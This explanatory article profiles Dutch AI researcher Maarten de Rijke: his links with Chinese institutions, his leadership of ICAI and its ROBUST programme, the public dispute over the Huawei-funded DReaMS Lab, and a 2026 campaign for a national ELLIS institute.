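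De Rijke himself was Adjunct Chair Professor at Shandong from 2019 to 2022 and Distinguished Visiting Professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2021 to 2024, according to his University of Amsterdam honours list. Visitors also came to his Amsterdam lab, including Ziyi Ye of Tsinghua, who stayed for three months from November 2023. Four of De Rijke's graduates went to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, and one of them, Fei Cai, later co-supervised another of the four.

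His main collaborator on robustness is Ruqing Zhang, who was a postdoc in the lab in 2022 and 2023 and then moved to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. One of their 2025 papers, *Attack-in-the-Chain*, uses language models to attack ranking systems whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. Their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2026), listed on the University of Amsterdam staff page, covers deliberate attacks and data unlike what a system was trained on. UNITE's aim of resilience covers the same two problems. Yixing Fan, who co-wrote both publications, was also a postdoc in Amsterdam, in 2024 and 2025.

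## What has he led in Dutch AI research?

Besides running his own group, De Rijke has organised research across institutions. From 2011 to 2016 he headed the national information retrieval team in COMMIT, a public-private research programme, according to the University of Amsterdam. From 2014 to 2017 he was also director of Amsterdam Data Science, a partnership between the city's two research universities, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and CWI. By 2018 he was scientific leader of Digital Society, a joint programme of the Dutch universities.

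Early that year he became director of ICAI, the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, which he still leads. On 1 September 2018 he also became a university professor. The university's Executive Board appoints university professors, generally for five years, to work across disciplines. His was the first of four new chairs in AI, and the other three were for medical imaging, the humanities and law. The University of Amsterdam announced at the time that he would develop algorithms for use in many domains and work with colleagues from medicine, law and the humanities on a university-wide research agenda for AI. He has held the title for more than eight years, so the university has presumably extended the appointment.

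For a while he combined these posts with a job at Ahold Delhaize, the retail group that owns Albert Heijn and Bol. An undated TU Delft biography lists him as "VP Personalization and Relevance" and senior research fellow at the company. It also includes his university professorship, so he held the job at some point after September 2018. His current University of Amsterdam biography omits the job, so he has probably given it up.

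### How an ICAI lab works

In an ICAI lab, one or more universities do research with an outside partner over several years. ICAI's listed partners include the chipmaker Qualcomm, the broadcaster RTL, Booking.com and the Dutch police. The universities and the outside partner design the research agenda together, so a company has a say in which questions the lab studies.

De Rijke calls the principle "twin-win". Researchers publish openly, and their partners get solutions proven in practice. For search researchers, the main attraction is access to real users. His group, for example, had to test its correction for trust bias on simulated clicks, whereas a large web shop has millions of real ones.

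The most detailed public account of a lab's contract comes from Frank van Harmelen, a VU Amsterdam computer scientist who co-directed the Huawei-funded DReaMS Lab. In *A derailing social discussion is a risk factor*, an interview with the university's independent newspaper, Ad Valvas, he explained that the university recruits the researchers and Huawei does not employ them. They may publish everything, but they first show each article to Huawei, which has a month to apply for a patent. The software is open source, though some users may have to pay, depending on the licence. Van Harmelen said that negotiations with Elsevier, ING and Qualcomm were "basically about the same thing", so other labs probably have similar terms.

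Companies and the government share the cost. De Rijke and Esther Smit, ICAI's business director, describe two kinds of arrangement in *Einde aan een Nederlandse traditie in onderzoek en innovatie?* ("End of a Dutch tradition in research and innovation?"). In two NWO schemes, companies contribute about 30% of a project's budget. Under the PPS allowance, a subsidy from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the government contributed about 30% and companies most of the rest.

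The government abolished the subsidy in 2024. De Rijke and Smit appealed to Dick Schoof's cabinet to support projects that start with companies as well as those on the government's own agenda. They wrote that partnerships relying on large company contributions were declining rapidly. They gave no figures, and they run an organisation that benefited from the subsidy, but ending a subsidy for company-led research would probably reduce such partnerships to some extent.

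ICAI had 30 labs in 2021, according to the University of Amsterdam. The total announced in 2023 was 46, including 17 new labs, so the number of older labs was 29, one fewer than in 2021. Labs open and close over time. For example, after Delta Lab 1, the university and Bosch started a successor, Delta Lab 2.

Counts of PhD students vary more. ECP (2021), a Dutch platform for discussion of the information society, summarised a talk in which De Rijke spoke of 28 labs and about 500 PhD students. He and Smit later wrote that almost 350 PhD students and more than 150 companies and other organisations were involved. The lower student figure is probably more reliable, since they wrote it themselves and the other comes from someone's notes of a talk.

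### ROBUST

The 17 new labs belong to ROBUST, a ten-year programme on trustworthy AI that De Rijke leads. It has funding for 170 PhD positions, or ten per lab. The University of Amsterdam announced in 2023 that the programme would recruit 85 people at the start and another 85 five years later, so the second round is about two years away. A Dutch PhD usually takes about four years, so most of the first group should still be working on their theses.

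ICAI's *ROBUST program* names six dimensions of trustworthy AI: accuracy, explainability, reliability, repeatability, resilience and safety. Roughly speaking, an AI system that looks for tumours on medical scans is accurate if it finds them, and explainable if a radiologist can see what led to its answer. It is reliable if it works equally well for men and women, repeatable if the same scan gives the same result twice, and resilient if it can cope with images from a new type of scanner. It is safe if its mistakes don't put patients in danger. Explainability was not on the list in 2021. Accuracy, reliability and resilience are also the aims of UNITE.

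The labs are also supposed to contribute to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which range from reducing poverty to limiting climate change. The goals are so broad that almost any useful application in health, energy or food would fit them.

The programme became smaller between its approval and its launch:

| | 2021 | 2023 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | over €95 million | €87.3 million |
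| NWO's contribution | €25 million | €25 million |
| Knowledge institutes | 21 | 17 |
| Companies | 23 | 19 |
| Other partners | 10 | 15 |

NWO's contribution stayed the same, so the other funders' contributions must have fallen by about €8 million, probably because some of them withdrew. The 2021 figure was for a proposal that NWO had only just agreed to support, and by the time the programme was running it had four fewer companies and four fewer knowledge institutes. However, neither the university nor ICAI gives a reason in its description of the programme, and the remaining funders may also have changed their contributions.

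Of the €87.3 million, €7.5 million comes from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. If that is on top of NWO's money, the remaining €55 million or so has to come from companies, knowledge institutes and other partners. ROBUST therefore depends heavily on the kind of joint investment that De Rijke and Smit were worried about.

### The dispute over Huawei

On 15 May 2020 the University of Amsterdam and VU Amsterdam signed a contract with Huawei, the Chinese technology company, to set up the DReaMS Lab. The name stands for "Dialogues, REAsoning and Multi-linguality for Search", according to Amsterdam Data Science's *VU, UvA and Huawei Launch DREAMS Lab*. Huawei would pay €3.5 million over four years, enough for nine researchers. De Rijke and Van Harmelen directed the lab, and Piek Vossen of VU Amsterdam was the third professor involved.

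The research sounded harmless. Van Harmelen wanted a search engine that would show useful Italian pages to someone searching in English, or tell whether a person who types "pizza" wants to bake one or buy one. Huawei needed search technology because American sanctions had cut its phones off from Google's.

The newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* revealed the universities' deal with Huawei in August. According to DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam universities signed deal with controversial tech giant Huawei* (2020), the universities had gone ahead despite government warnings. TU Delft's newspaper Delta reported that MPs from five parties demanded an explanation and that the cabinet gave a 21-page answer.

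MPs asked whether a dictatorship could use better search technology to track down and intimidate people. Education minister Ingrid van Engelshoven replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2020), the lower house's record of written answers, that it could, as one source of data among many. She added that there were no concrete signs that anyone would use this lab's results that way. The contract was with Huawei's Finnish branch and concerned search for consumers. She also wrote that the cabinet had no formal role in approving or rejecting such agreements, because universities decide whom they work with.

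In October 2020 more than thirty people, most of them from Dutch universities, objected on human rights grounds in an open letter, *Funding Matters*. They accused Huawei of using forced Uighur labour, helping to build the surveillance system China uses to control the Uighurs, and setting up spyware for the Ugandan government. They argued that Huawei needed respectable allies in Europe and that the two universities were giving it legitimacy. They wanted Dutch universities to consider any company's human rights record before working with it, wherever it came from.

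They also criticised how the universities had vetted the deal. The universities had asked whether the researchers could publish freely and choose their own staff, and the security services had looked at the risks to the Netherlands. They wrote that nobody had weighed the consequences for people elsewhere. The University of Amsterdam's general ethics committee had reportedly not met for two years and had no chair.

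The UvA COR, the works council that represents staff across the university, was more moderate. It accepted that the deal was legally sound and that the university had chosen its partner with care, but it wanted an ethics committee to give a public opinion before the university entered into any such agreement. It also warned that the lab would affect the reputation of every researcher at the university. This seems to have been a real concern, since a few months later the University of Amsterdam (2021) emphasised that the researchers in Human(e) AI, its programme on the social consequences of AI, did not work with Huawei or receive its money.

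It was mostly Van Harmelen who defended the lab in public. In Times Higher Education's *Amsterdam's AI lab seen as test case for Huawei collaboration* (2020), he listed three safeguards: the researchers were free to publish, the universities employed them, and all the data stayed on university servers that Huawei staff could not access. He had asked the education ministry and the security services for their views on the deal, not for permission, and he said they were happy with these measures. He also said that many other universities worked with Huawei. Hofstede (2025), in *The Netherlands*, a briefing on academic ties with China, counted seven Dutch universities that worked with Huawei.

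He told Ad Valvas that the researchers had insisted on one change to the project. A draft of the part on filtering offensive text listed "cultural conflicts" among the things to detect, and they had this removed as too political, particularly in a Chinese context. The change shows academics influencing a company's plans, but also that those plans were at first less neutral than the talk of pizza suggests.

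In late 2020 *The Washington Post* reported that Huawei had tested software for recognising Uighurs. Van Harmelen condemned this but was not surprised. He argued in Ad Valvas' *Should one always refuse to partner up with controversial companies?* that working with Huawei's European branch could encourage better practices inside the company. He compared the lab to research with Shell on sustainable energy, and said that, unlike facial recognition, his field had no direct application to human rights abuses. VU Amsterdam's board went further, saying the lab's search technology "cannot be used for these kinds of purposes", which is hard to reconcile with the minister's answer a few weeks earlier.

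De Rijke's own view is harder to establish. Ad Valvas and Times Higher Education quoted Van Harmelen but not him. *Funding Matters* reports that the lab's leaders, as a group, argued that the same rules and guarantees applied as in their work with ING, Ahold and Elsevier. His university replied that the results would be open and that the contract guaranteed academic freedom.

These replies address the concerns about security and academic freedom fairly well, but they do less to answer the critics' main objection, that Huawei might gain respectability from working with the researchers. A right to publish protects the researchers but doesn't prevent this. Van Harmelen's best answer was that engagement can change a company, but he admitted that a contract of this size would have little impact on a business with an annual turnover of over a hundred billion.

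The lab survived the dispute. Snetselaar, Frerks and colleagues did fieldwork on the case and found, in *Knowledge security* (2022), that it put the risks of foreign research partnerships high on the Dutch political agenda. In July 2021 the universities' association published a framework for assessing those risks. The University of Amsterdam now has a standing committee that advises on outside partners, and its concerns include human rights. The university's *Frequently asked questions on collaborations* describes three cases in which the board followed the committee's advice not to continue a partnership in its existing form, including one with the China Scholarship Council. This is close to what the works council had asked for.

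It is unclear how the DReaMS Lab ended. The four years would have run out in 2024. In December 2025 Hofstede still counted the Amsterdam centre among Huawei's most intensive collaborations in the Netherlands, and in November 2026 VU Amsterdam's *Dreams lab* still described it in the present tense. Neither mentions a renewal, and university web pages often stay online after the projects they describe have ended.

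### "Aren't we doing far too little?"

De Rijke had given his general view of such risks in the University of Amsterdam interview, about two years before the dispute. He agreed with people who fear that machines are taking away our autonomy. He thought this began with the first tool, and gave satellite navigation as a recent example, since many of us can no longer read a map. He expected people to hand over many more cognitive skills in the near future. But he said he never heard anyone express the fear "aren't we doing far too little?" He argued that if fear holds us back, we will fail to solve social problems we can already see coming.

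He did not want progress for its own sake, and he accepted that people will always abuse some well-meant inventions. He proposed educating people and understanding the technology well enough to intervene when necessary. This is reasonable, but it requires somebody who can intervene. In the Huawei case, critics complained that the university had no functioning body to do so.

In a talk in October 2021, he applied the same idea to the Netherlands. ICAI had started from the belief that too little was happening in Dutch AI, and he described the labs as a way for the country to take "ownership" of the technology. When someone asked about companies like Google buying up talent, he replied that people will stay if you give them a challenge. He also thought that supervision was not enough, and that government and parliament needed people who understood how to build and use AI.

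Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was then at Stanford, challenged him on who would benefit. Anyone can read an open publication, but only the largest companies have the data, computing power and money to make full use of it. De Rijke replied that the Netherlands had national computing facilities open to everyone and that researchers there shared their models.

### The campaign for a national institute

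Five years later, a group of Dutch technology entrepreneurs argued that those resources were spread too thinly. Monterie (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Actie voor nationale bundeling van academisch ai-onderzoek*, that they are campaigning for a national institute within ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Supporters include Bol, Booking.com and the online supermarket Picnic. The Netherlands already has ELLIS sites in Amsterdam, Delft and Nijmegen, with more than 160 researchers in total. The new institute would hire its own staff, choose its own direction and concentrate on fundamental research, with more computing and engineering than any single university can afford. The campaigners admit that the Netherlands can't match Silicon Valley's salaries, and hope to attract people with the depth of the research instead.

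Under their plan, the ELLIS institute would do fundamental research, ICAI would do applied research, and a proposed National Agency for Disruptive Innovation (NADI) would help turn AI into business. More than eighty organisations, including all the Dutch universities, had already called on parliament to set up NADI, according to Holland High Tech's *Launch of NADI* (2026).

De Rijke does not appear to have taken a public position on the campaign. He has ties to both sides of the proposed division, as director of ICAI and as an ELLIS Fellow. The division would also give ICAI a narrower role than he has given it so far, since the University of Amsterdam presented ROBUST in 2023 as "boosting fundamental AI research". In his 2021 talk, he also didn't want people inventing the same wheel in ten places, but thought they could avoid it by developing open-source software.
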